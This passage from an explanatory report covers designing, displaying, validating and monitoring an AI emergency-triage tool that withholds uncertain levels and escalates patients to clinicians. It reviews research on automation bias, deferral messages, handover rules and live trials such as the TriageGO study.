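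Another weakness of budgets is that the tool may escalate more or fewer patients than planned. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026), a study of blood-pressure warnings during surgery, set alert budgets on one group of patients and notes that the alert rate in new patients may differ. The study also distinguishes a budget from an analysis of benefit, because a budget doesn't account for the relative harm of missed and unnecessary warnings. An emergency department that can handle 40 escalations may need 60.

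The third approach keeps every escalation and ranks the queue by urgency, with a limit on how long anyone can wait. Ranking alone is risky because the tool escalated these patients when its estimate of their level was uncertain, so its ranking of their urgency is also doubtful. A very sick patient could sit at the bottom of the list while new arrivals keep moving ahead. The time limit protects that patient because, when it expires, the nurse assigns a level without waiting any longer for the senior clinician.

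The simulated department in *Machine learning-based patient selection in an emergency department* (2022) has a maximum waiting time for each triage level, but an escalated patient has no level yet. The limit on the wait for a second opinion therefore has to be short enough for someone who turns out to be level 2. *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department* uses a threshold of 15 minutes from arrival to the first contact with a triage nurse, which it describes as administrative rather than clinical. If a patient has already waited 15 minutes for the nurse, another 15 for a second opinion is hard to justify.

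For most departments, a fixed cut-off with a ranked queue and a time limit looks like the safest combination. The budget is still useful for planning if designers base it on a busy evening rather than an average day. If a department can't staff the escalations that safety requires, it can limit which patients the tool covers, or not use the tool.

### Signs of a bad cut-off

#### Staff ignore escalations

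If the tool escalates too many patients, staff may stop responding. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 primary-care clinicians who received more than a million reminders and 326,203 drug alerts. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw did not affect acceptance, and clinicians did not gradually tire of new reminders.

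These associations come from comparing clinicians in a calmer setting than an emergency department. They suggest that the number of messages about each patient matters more than how busy the clinician is, so a tool should not escalate the same patient again every time someone edits the record. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts on hospital wards, such as staff ignoring alarms or switching them off. Timing also matters, since clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a chart for another purpose.

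An escalation is harder to dismiss than a reminder, because somebody still has to assign the patient a triage level. But staff can assign one without assessing the patient carefully. Warning signs include second assessments that never happen, assessments that take ten seconds, and clinicians who give nearly every escalated patient level 3.

#### One group is escalated far more often

A single cut-off can affect groups very differently. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that models tend to be less certain about groups with few examples in the training data. If the tool escalates 15% of patients who speak the local language and 60% of those who need an interpreter, and each escalation adds 20 minutes of waiting, the average wait grows by three minutes for the first group and twelve for the second.

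If the tool is worse at triaging patients who need an interpreter, it should escalate more of them. Forcing escalation rates to match across groups would give those patients more wrong triage levels. The tool can also fail a group by escalating too few of the patients it would triage wrongly. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model abstain can raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups, because abstaining helps most where the model was already accurate. Models trained to have similar accuracy across groups before any abstention did much better, and their accuracy improved in every group as they abstained more.

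The department should therefore compare groups on their escalation rate, added wait, and under-triage rate among cases the tool did not escalate. A group's escalation rate may be high because the tool is reacting to missing information, for example if nurses often skip the pain score or write shorter notes when no interpreter is available. In that case, an interpreter at the triage desk would do more good than a new cut-off.

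#### The tool escalates almost nobody

A low escalation rate saves staff time, but it can also mean that the model is overconfident, or that the hospital's software fills in missing vital signs with normal values before passing the data to the tool. If the designers expected 40 escalations a day based on testing and the live tool produces four, they should find out why before treating the low rate as a success.

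Errors made by a tool like this can also go undetected. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system gets feedback on its answer only when an expert reviews the case. If early results lead it to overestimate its accuracy on one kind of case, it stops deferring such cases and never gets the evidence to correct the estimate. Their method therefore uses a pessimistic estimate of accuracy for any confidence level with few reviewed cases, and defers more of those cases at first. A department can get the missing evidence more directly by having experts review a random sample of the cases the tool didn't defer every month, however confident the tool was.

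## What staff see and do when the tool withholds a level

After choosing a cut-off, a department must decide what the nurse sees when a patient falls below it and what staff do next. The argument for hiding a doubtful level is that clinicians tend to follow the level they see. Experiments support this, but they also suggest that telling clinicians a prediction is missing can change their decisions, sometimes for the worse.

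### How readily clinicians follow wrong advice

The clearest experiments come from areas of medicine other than triage. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

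The drop in accuracy overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists. Separating the two effects would require a set of mammograms read with no suggestion. Still, inexperienced radiologists who got only a fifth of mammograms right almost certainly did worse than they would have alone. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it, so a department can't rely on senior staff to ignore a wrong level.

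Reading heart tracings is closer to emergency work. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the mistake led to unnecessary drugs. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed the same bias towards accepting a machine's mistakes when they used a large language model.

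None of this shows how often a triage nurse would follow a wrong level. But *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure as conditions that make automation bias more likely, and a busy triage desk has all three. The article also notes that various measures can reduce the bias but none reliably removes it.

### When the model defers to the clinician

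Simulations of escalation usually assume that a clinician who gets no recommendation will decide as if the tool didn't exist. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states, nearly all of whom worked in hospital medicine. About three quarters were physicians, and most of the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners.

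Clinicians worked through written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of the three, or none of them. Clinicians read the history, examination findings, blood results and chest X-ray, estimated how likely each condition was, and chose among antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the correct diagnoses.

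Each clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six with a model's score for each condition. Three of the six cases contained at least one unreliable prediction. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the unreliable ones. Before continuing, clinicians in the second group had to confirm that a deferral was not an opinion either way and that they should make their own assessment.

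The deferral mechanism was idealised, because the researchers used the known correct diagnoses to choose which 28 of the model's 135 predictions to withhold. Only about one in ten of those 28 was right. No real tool can identify its own errors so well. The advantage of this design is that any remaining problem comes from how clinicians respond to the message, not from a poor choice of cases.

These are the results for the conditions with unreliable predictions. The missed rates are shares of patients with the condition, and the rates of false diagnosis and unnecessary treatment are shares of patients without it.

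| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Clinicians followed the bad predictions when they saw them. Withholding the predictions restored diagnostic accuracy almost completely and eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments. But clinicians still missed as many treatments as when they saw the bad predictions. The rise in missed treatments, from 31% to 42%, was statistically significant, while the rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not.

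The model still helped where it was reliable. On the other 107 predictions, which every clinician saw during the six AI cases, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in one group and 83% in the other.

#### Why clinicians missed more treatments

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean the model had found nothing, even though they had confirmed that a deferral didn't mean this. Or the conditions with a score may have come to mind more easily and seemed more likely, drawing attention away from the one without a score.

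Prior experience with such tools may affect how clinicians respond to deferrals. Among clinicians who had never used one in practice, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points when the model deferred, compared with 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced group also contained more physicians, more men and more older people, which could explain the result. The difference is still a reason to train staff on deferrals before a tool goes live.

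The evidence for the rise in missed treatments is also weaker than the study's title implies. The researchers had named diagnostic accuracy in advance as the main outcome, and it hardly changed. The three cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the task could have affected the comparison. Case order can't explain a difference between the two randomised groups, but those groups missed almost the same share of treatments. The participants were also answering an online survey, with no patient in front of them.

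#### What this could mean for triage

A triage tool gives one level per patient, so when it defers, there are usually no other scores to distract the nurse. However, the nurse may wrongly take the missing level as reassurance. If the tool displays a warning for patients it rates as urgent, a patient without one may look safe. A missed treatment in the experiment corresponds roughly to under-triage.

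A small rise in clinicians' under-triage rate could remove most of the benefit of escalation. In the earlier CRS-Triage calculation, escalating 200 of every 1,000 patients reduces the number under-triaged from 96 to 68 if clinicians under-triage 15% of the escalated patients. If the escalation message raised that rate by 11 points, as much as missed treatments rose in the experiment, clinicians would under-triage 52 of the 200, and the total would be 90. Nobody has shown that this happens at triage, but a department can check by comparing nurses' accuracy on similar cases with and without the message.

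The same department should also check what else the screen shows. If the software withholds the triage level but still displays "sepsis risk: low", the nurse has partial information similar to what the clinicians in Jabbour's study had. Hiding such scores for escalated patients seems sensible unless testers have shown that the scores remain reliable for those patients.

### What to reveal when the tool defers

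In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) compared four messages on a much simpler task. They asked 198 people recruited online to judge whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs that a model had deferred on, 20 with each message.

| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
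| Only that the model deferred | 61.9% |
| Only the model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from the averages in the paper. Telling people that the model had deferred helped them, perhaps because they realised the photograph was difficult and looked more carefully. Also showing them the model's prediction removed most of that benefit. This is evidence against showing a nurse an uncertain triage level with a warning.

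The prediction did more harm when it was wrong than good when it was right. Compared with no message, it lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on photographs the model had misjudged and raised it by 5.1 points on the others. If $q$ is the share of deferred cases on which the model is right, showing the prediction helps only when

$$5.1\,q > 8.7\,(1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > \frac{8.7}{13.8} \approx 0.63$$

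The model was right on half of the photographs in the experiment, by design, and on about 58% of all the cases it had deferred on. The threshold for triage nurses may be quite different. But a tool like CRS-Triage, which was right on about 31% of the patients it escalated in MC-MED, would fall far short of a threshold near 63%.

Bondi and colleagues explain the imbalance by noting that the same photographs tended to be hard for both people and the model. Most people already agreed with the model when it was right, so its prediction could add little, but when it was wrong people were close to guessing and easy to mislead. Participants also moved towards the model's answer more often when they were unsure (11.6%) than when they were confident (4.5%), and a tired nurse with a puzzling patient is similarly unsure.

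The deferral notice raised accuracy in this experiment but not in Jabbour's. Knowing that a case is hard can't fully explain the gain, since Jabbour's clinicians also rated the cases slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale, against 1.17 without AI) but were no more accurate. The photograph task had only one question, so participants never had to combine a missing answer with the answers they had. Its main measure was overall accuracy, which can hide a shift from false alarms to missed animals. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise.

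### Four ways to display a difficult case

The patient's record from the earlier examples gives probabilities of 30% for level 2, 55% for level 3 and 15% for level 4. A designer has at least four choices in this case.

| Display | What the nurse sees |
|---|---|
| A level with a confidence figure | "ESI 3, confidence 55%" |
| A range | "ESI 2 or 3" |
| No level, with a reason | "No level recommended. The record fits more than one level." |
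| The nurse's level first | An empty field, and the tool's output only after the nurse has filled it in |

#### A level with a confidence figure

A confidence figure lets the nurse combine the tool's estimate with things it can't detect, such as grey skin or a frightened expression. This may work well at 95%, but a figure of 55% is easy to misread because it doesn't show that most of the remaining probability is on level 2, the dangerous side. People also interpret probabilities unreliably, and the Serengeti results suggest that the level will influence them even when they know the tool is unsure.

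An explanation next to the level may not reduce over-reliance much. In an experiment on tutoring decisions in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect on over-reliance. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw no suggestion made fewer errors than people who saw one. Even experienced tutors who saw only the AI's label were wrong on about 66% of those questions.

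#### A range of levels

A range, such as a prediction set, reflects the tool's uncertainty better than a single level and still gives the nurse some information. But someone has to choose a level from it. If the range is levels 2 and 3, a nurse with a full waiting room may choose 3, and may not consider level 1 because it isn't listed.

When the tool gives a range of levels, the safest rule is to treat the patient at the most urgent level in the range until a clinician has assessed them. A range is still a partial recommendation, and neither Jabbour's team nor Bondi's tested one. A department that prefers ranges should test them with its own nurses before relying on them.

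#### No level, with a reason

When the tool withholds a level, clinicians have no suggested number to settle on. Clinicians in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for time-critical emergencies, had fewer concerns about AI that gathered information than about AI that recommended an action. One warned that people "start to anchor on the AI unconsciously". An emergency physician changed some decisions after seeing a recommendation and wasn't always sure the changes were right. But some participants worried that gathered information could be incomplete or misleading.

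When the tool withholds a level, it should show a reason that helps the nurse decide what to do. If the reason is "blood pressure missing", the nurse can measure it. If it is "tool not tested in pregnancy", the nurse knows not to expect a level. "Low confidence" is useless because the nurse can't act on it. A reason such as "possible sepsis" hints at the level, so it belongs in a separate alert with its own testing.

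The wording also has to keep the nurse from taking the message as reassurance, as some clinicians evidently did with "The model defers to you." A better message might be "No level recommended. This patient could be at any level, including 1 or 2." The software should never leave the field empty or show the message in the colour it uses for low-risk patients.

#### The nurse's own level first

In the fourth option, the nurse triages the patient and enters a level before seeing the tool's recommendation. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before they see the answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI, but Bondi and colleagues point out that the study didn't look at tools that defer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* sets out the same idea for decisions about criminal guilt.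 People who have already given a judgement should be less willing to exchange it for a wrong one.

In the trial reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, members of the public judged a case, used a symptom checker and then judged the case again. Participants who were right at first kept their answer in 21 of the 29 cases where the app was wrong. Those who were wrong at first switched to the right answer in only 63 of the 170 cases where the app was right. People who commit to an answer first seem to resist both good and bad advice. The trial had no group that saw the app's answer first, so it can't show how much the order mattered, and nurses may behave differently.

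This order also prevents the notice from influencing the nurse's choice of level when the tool escalates, because the nurse has already chosen before the notice appears. The department can then let the nurse change to a more urgent level at once but require a second clinician for a change to a less urgent one. Each entry gives the designers a record of what the nurse would have done without the tool.

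Having nurses reach their own decision first takes time, however, and emergency departments buy the software partly to save time. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* reports that an AI system at one Chinese emergency department reduced average triage time by 23%. The extra step would probably undo much of a saving like that.

For a new tool, combining the last two displays is probably best. The nurse enters a level for every patient. The tool then shows its own level if its confidence is high enough, and otherwise shows only a reason for withholding one. If the two levels disagree, that prompts a second look. But the tool should report a missing or impossible measurement immediately, so that the nurse can correct it before choosing a level.

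Asking nurses for their own level every time also protects the patients whom the tool doesn't escalate. Once nurses learn that the tool withholds a level in uncertain cases, they may trust the levels it gives more. That trust would be partly misplaced, because the tool under-triages some patients without escalating them.

### The handover

The department needs a handover procedure that staff can follow on a bad night without thinking about it, because a message on a screen doesn't pass the patient to anyone. The procedure below is a proposal, and its time limits are starting points for local testing, not established standards.

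| Question | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Who receives the patient? | A named senior nurse or doctor on each shift, with a named deputy |
| Within what time? | Acknowledges within 3 minutes and reaches the patient within 10 |
| With which facts? | Age, complaint in the patient's own words, vital signs and when the nurse took them, anything missing, and the reason for escalation |
| What priority applies meanwhile? | Ahead of level 3 patients and within sight of the triage desk |
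| What if nobody responds? | The system calls the deputy at 3 minutes. At 10 minutes, the triage nurse makes the decision and chooses the more urgent level if torn between two |
| When do staff repeat vital signs? | Immediately for a missing or implausible value, and in full when the second clinician arrives or the patient looks worse |
| When does the tool run again? | Once, after staff have added or corrected a value |

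A withheld level should not delay care for a patient who is obviously ill. If the nurse finds that the patient meets the criteria for level 1 or 2 at the first two ESI questions, that level applies at once, whatever the tool shows. The nurse calls the second clinician only for patients who would otherwise go to the waiting room, which also limits how often senior staff are called.

The provisional priority needs particular care if software manages the queue. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* mentions systems that could reorder an emergency triage queue with little human input. If nobody has specified where such a system should place a patient without a level, the blank field may put that patient at the bottom of the list. The department should test this before the tool goes live by escalating a dummy patient and checking where the name appears.

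Placing every escalated patient ahead of level 3 over-triages many of them. This is tolerable because it lasts at most ten minutes and mostly means a chair near the desk, not a bed. It would be much less tolerable if the second clinician routinely took an hour, because level 3 patients would then be waiting behind people with sprained ankles.

The second clinician should not see the tool's probabilities, for the same reasons that the nurse should not. It may also be better if the nurse doesn't mention the level they chose until the second clinician has formed a view, because a confident "I've got her down as a 3" from a trusted colleague can also influence that view. The nurse should still pass on any specific worry, because a remark such as "she looks worse than her numbers" contains information that isn't in the record.

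The limit on repeat runs prevents staff from repeatedly adjusting the record to get a level from the tool. If the tool first escalated the patient because a blood pressure was missing and the nurse has now measured it, a second run is reasonable, and the tool may show a level if the complete record passes every check. If it escalates the patient again, a person has to decide. If the patient deteriorates later, the nurse responds to the patient's condition without waiting for the tool.

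### One patient

The 58-year-old with the unfamiliar headache, who had no blood pressure on record, shows how this would work. The details that follow are invented.

The patient reaches the triage desk at 19:00. She is alert, rates her pain at 6 out of 10 and has a normal heart rate, breathing rate and temperature. The automatic cuff fails twice, and the tool immediately prompts the nurse for a blood pressure. The nurse finds a larger cuff and gets a reading of 186/104. The nurse sees no reason for level 1, considers level 2, and enters level 3.

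At 19:02 the tool runs on the complete record. Levels 2 and 3 are both plausible, so it escalates the case. The nurse sees the message "No level recommended. The record fits more than one level. This patient could be at any level, including 1 or 2." She moves the woman to a chair beside the desk, and the system alerts the senior nurse.

The senior nurse is in the resuscitation room and doesn't acknowledge the alert, so at 19:05 the system calls the deputy, a doctor. The doctor arrives at 19:09, knowing the complaint, the vital signs and the reason for escalation but not the nurse's level. He measures the vital signs again and asks how quickly the pain came on. It reached its worst within a minute, and her neck has since become stiff. Both are warning signs of bleeding around the brain. He assigns level 2 and orders a scan.

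If nobody had come by 19:12, the nurse would have had to decide alone. She had already hesitated between levels 2 and 3, so she would have assigned level 2 under the rule. If the woman had become drowsy at 19:06, the nurse would have taken her straight to a treatment room without waiting for the doctor.

With the first kind of display, the nurse would have seen "ESI 3, confidence 55%" before deciding. She was already inclined towards level 3, so she might never have asked anyone else. The tool didn't find the bleed in either version. Withholding the level helped only by bringing a second person to the patient before she went to the waiting room, and that person happened to ask the right question. If a hurried doctor had glanced at the screen and confirmed level 3, the procedure would have been worthless.

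### Responsibility and the risk of overriding the tool

Nurses have to be willing to disagree with the tool, and some are unsure what would happen to them if they did. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 18 triage nurses at two Shanghai hospitals. Ten of the nurses had used a triage system. The nurses expected such systems to save time and reduce differences caused by fatigue or inexperience. They also worried about accuracy in complex cases and were unsure where the tool's role ended and their own began.

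One nurse interviewed by Mao and colleagues said that staff were not unwilling to trust AI, but "we do not know what its judgment logic is". A tool that gives a reason for each escalation answers a small part of this complaint, because it explains why the tool withheld a level but not how it assigns levels to other patients. The study recorded opinions, not behaviour, and eight of the interviewees had never used a triage system.

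A larger survey, *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), covered 162 triage nurses at nine Shanghai emergency departments, all of whom had used the same AI system for at least three months. The system recommends a level, and the nurse can accept, question or override it but remains responsible for the final decision.

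The researchers measured psychological safety, meaning a nurse's sense that they can question or override the system, or report a concern about it, without blame or punishment. Nurses who felt safer viewed the tool more favourably. The standardised coefficient was 0.40, so a nurse one standard deviation higher on psychological safety was about 0.4 standard deviations higher on attitude, with the other factors held constant. The coefficient was 0.39 for finding the tool's reasons understandable and 0.48 for finding that it suited the work.

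Jiang and colleagues also asked nurses about perceived risk, including clinical error, unclear law and professional accountability. The link between a favourable attitude to the tool and an intention to use it was slightly weaker among nurses who saw more risk, but the confidence interval for this effect included zero. Each nurse completed one questionnaire, once, so the answers can't show that a safer workplace causes nurses to like the tool. An intention to use the tool also doesn't show that a nurse will override it when it is wrong.

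Nurses have reason to fear overriding the software, because they can point to it if they follow a wrong level but have no such defence if they override a right one. A surgical trainee in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* said they might be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency. The trainee assumed the AI had learned from the best standard but had no idea how accurate it was. When the tool withholds a doubtful level and escalates the patient, the nurse is free of that pressure because there is nothing to override. But unless the second clinician actually comes, the nurse is solely responsible for some of the hardest patients in the department.

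A department can settle some of this in its own written policy, whatever the law requires of human oversight. The policy should state who is responsible for an escalated patient at each stage, including the minutes before the second clinician arrives. It should allow nurses to request a second assessment even when the tool assigns a level with high confidence, and forbid managers from using the number of requests to judge performance. When staff review errors, they should examine cases where nurses accepted a wrong level as closely as cases where they overrode a correct one. If only overrides lead to awkward questions, nurses will soon learn that agreeing with the tool is safer for them, even if it isn't safer for the patient.

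## Validation, approval and monitoring

A department should test a triage tool and its handover procedure in stages before relying on them. Testing starts with stored records, where a wrong triage level harms nobody, and moves to live care only after the tool has passed all the earlier stages.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Later patients at the same hospital | Whether accuracy and the answer rate hold up over time | Other hospitals, live data, staff behaviour |
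| Patients at other hospitals | Whether the competence boundary and cut-offs still work | Live data, staff behaviour |
| Silent mode | How the tool copes with live data, and how many patients it would escalate each hour | Staff behaviour |
| Simulated shift | What staff do with levels and escalation messages | Real workload, effects on patients |
| Controlled live introduction | Whether staff and tool together triage better than staff alone | Rare harms, later changes |

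### Stored records from later months and other hospitals

The designers should freeze the model, the cut-offs and the exclusion rules, then test the tool on patients who arrived after the training data ended. Testing it on a random sample of patients from the same months as the training data can't show how it performs when the hospital changes its triage form or a bad flu season begins.

A 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, used this design to test a model that predicts hospital admission. The researchers trained it on 1.8 million past visits and tested it on 46,912 visits in September and October 2024, while triage nurses recorded their own predictions. The model was right for 85.4% of patients and the nurses for 81.6%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone. The study tested predictions of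 admission, not urgency, but it shows that a nurse and a tool together don't always do better than the tool alone, so testers have to measure the combination.

Results from one hospital may not hold at another. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, cite the sepsis score built into Epic's widely used hospital records software. When researchers at the University of Michigan checked it on their own patients, it performed much worse than Epic had reported and gave too many false alarms. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a large external test of Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University Hospital, on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments in another health system.

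Designers of a tool that escalates difficult cases should test it twice at a new hospital. The first test keeps the original cut-offs, to see whether the tool escalates more patients when the population is unfamiliar. If errors rise among the cases it triages itself but the escalation rate doesn't, the tool's checks for difficult cases are failing. For the second test, the designers recalibrate the tool on some local patients and test it on others, which shows how it would perform for a buyer at that hospital.

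### Silent mode

In silent mode, the tool runs on live patient data, but staff can't see its output. Live data is often messier than stored data. By the time a researcher extracts a record, someone may have corrected the blood pressure or added a medical history that the nurse didn't have. The tool should save a copy of each record when it runs so that testers can find these differences.

A department with 200 arrivals a day can measure its escalation rate in a week, because 1,400 patients are enough to estimate a 20% rate to within about 2 percentage points. Dangerous errors take far longer to measure. Checking serious misses against a 1% limit requires 300 patients who belong at level 1. If 1% of arrivals belong at that level, collecting them takes at least five months, and any smaller group takes longer.

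*Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* describes a similar test in Riyadh. Emergency physicians triaged patients as usual, and a research assistant then entered the same patients' details into ChatGPT (GPT-4). If the two triage levels differed, the consultant on duty assessed the case without knowing either one. This keeps the consultant's workload small, but it misses patients to whom the physician and the model gave the same wrong level. Typing in the details also bypasses the hospital's data feed, where many faults in a live tool would arise.

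Silent mode raises an ethical problem, because the tool will sometimes be right about a sick patient whom the nurse has sent to the waiting room. The department should decide beforehand how to handle these cases, for example by alerting a clinician outside the triage team whenever the tool gives level 1 and the nurse gives level 4 or 5. Testers must still count the nurse's original level in the results.

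### A simulated shift

A simulated shift tests the tool with staff who can see its output, which none of the earlier tests do. Nurses triage actors or written cases at a realistic pace, with interruptions, a growing queue and a senior clinician who is sometimes busy elsewhere. The testers include patients to whom they know the tool assigns the wrong triage level.

The nurses should work under three conditions, in random order: no tool, a tool that recommends a level for every patient, and the same tool with escalation. Without the second condition, the testers can't tell whether any benefit comes from the recommendations or from withholding some of them. They should give each nurse different cases in each condition, and vary which cases go with which condition from nurse to nurse, so that no condition gets easier patients.

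The simulation is the best place to test whether the escalation message makes nurses under-triage more often, as the experiment on withheld predictions suggests it could. Suppose nurses without the tool under-triage 15% of the difficult cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 26%, the testers need about 210 assessments of such cases in each condition. Twenty nurses could provide these if each assessed ten or eleven difficult cases per condition, although the testers would need more if under-triage rates vary a lot between nurses.

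### A controlled live introduction

Many hospitals switch a tool on and compare the months before with the months after. This is easy, but it can't separate the tool's effect from everything else that changed. Switching the tool on and off by week, in random order, is better because both conditions then cover the same season and staff. Randomising individual patients works less well because the same nurse would triage with and without the tool on one shift, and habits from one condition would carry over to the other. A group of hospitals can also start using the tool at randomly chosen dates and compare the departments that have it with those still waiting for it.

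A live trial needs thousands of patients. If nurses alone under-triage 60 of every 1,000 patients and the department hopes to reduce that to 48, it needs about 5,600 patients in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 200 arrivals a day, that takes eight weeks. Randomising whole weeks makes the trial longer, because patients who arrive in the same week share the same staff and crowding. Experts would also have to assign reference levels to more than 11,000 patients, so the department may have to review only a sample and run the trial for longer.

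Ideally, the live trial would also compare the escalating tool with a version that answers every case. But if earlier tests have shown that the tool's uncertain triage levels are dangerous, it would be hard to justify showing them to nurses who are treating real patients. The simulated shift may then be the only place to make that comparison.

### Pass criteria

A department needs separate criteria for the cases the software answers, the cases it hands to clinicians, and the combined result of staff and software, and should write them down before testing begins. The numbers below are examples, not established standards.

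| Patients | Measure | Example criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Answered cases | Level 1 patients for whom the tool recommends level 3, 4 or 5 | Upper 95% limit of 1% or less |
| Answered cases | Level 1 and 2 patients whom the tool under-triages | A smaller share than nurses under-triage when they assess the same patients unaided |
| Escalated cases | Second clinician reaches the patient within 10 minutes, when the procedure calls for one | At least 95% of cases, with evening shifts counted separately |
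| Escalated cases | Patients whom clinicians under-triage | A smaller share than the tool would have under-triaged |
| All patients | Under-triage after staff have made the final decision | Lower than without the tool, by more than chance would explain |
| All patients | Wait for level 2 patients whom the tool did not escalate | No more than 2 minutes longer than without the tool |

A triage tool can perform well on the cases it answers even if using it does harm overall. In the earlier CRS-Triage calculation, the tool under-triages just under 5% of the cases it answers, but 68 of every 1,000 patients are under-triaged overall if clinicians under-triage 15% of the cases it escalates. A department whose nurses under-triage only 60 per 1,000 on their own would be safer without the tool.

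The limit on waiting is needed because a tool could pass the safety criteria by escalating nearly every patient. Senior staff would then spend the shift at the triage desk while triaged patients waited for treatment.

### The tool studied in three emergency departments

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) is the most relevant study of triage software in live use. It followed the introduction of a tool in three emergency departments of one US health system. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool works and uses the same data for an economic analysis.

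Models trained separately for each department estimate the probabilities of critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the department, and admission to hospital. The inputs are age, sex, how the patient arrived, vital signs, the main complaint and current medical problems. If the probability of critical care or surgery reaches a set threshold, the tool recommends triage level 1 or 2. For other patients, the probability of admission determines whether it recommends level 3, 4 or 5.

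The nurse sees the recommended level and a plain-language explanation of what influenced it within seconds. JikGuard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a reposted press article about the study, reports that nurses indicated whether they agreed and then assigned their own level.

These descriptions do not suggest that the tool ever withholds a triage level, and Beckman Coulter's *TriageGO*, the manufacturer's page for what appears to be the same product, does not mention such a feature. The study can therefore show the value of the tool's recommendations, but not of escalating cases to clinicians.

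#### Results

The tool went live in each department at a different time between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before each launch with the 180 days after. The shares at levels 1 and 2 in this table are calculated from the published shares at the other levels.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
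| Level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median length of stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

After adjusting for other factors, the researchers attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes to the tool. Nurses using it also recognised more of the patients who went on to need critical care, according to JikGuard. The share of patients at levels 1 and 2 fell at the same time, so the nurses seem to have chosen the urgent patients better rather than simply giving urgent levels more freely.

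The growth in low-urgency levels is harder to judge. After the launch, nurses assigned level 4 or 5 to about 10,500 more patients than they would have at the old rate. Some of these patients probably got through the department faster because they were no longer over-triaged. Others may have been sicker than they looked. The study did not follow patients after they left the department, so it can't show how many came back or deteriorated at home.

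The before-and-after design adds more doubt because the two 180-day periods cover opposite halves of the year. If the first department launched in May 2021, its "before" period was a pandemic winter and spring, and its "after" period was mostly summer and autumn. Even after adjustment, changes in the number and severity of illnesses could explain part of the shift in triage levels and length of stay.

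Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Nurses with high agreement generally did better than the tool alone, and nurses with low agreement did worse than it. The high-agreement nurses may simply have been more skilled, as the researchers point out, so the comparison doesn't show that nurses should agree with the tool more often. When a tool is usually right, a good nurse will often agree with it even without seeing its recommendation.

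#### What the tool was worth to the hospitals

Visits with a recorded outcome rose by 9.6% after the launch, and hospital revenue from the departments rose from $138.3 million to $153.7 million. Levin and colleagues calculated that operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most of a department's costs are fixed, but by only $0.9 million if costs rise in proportion to the extra business.

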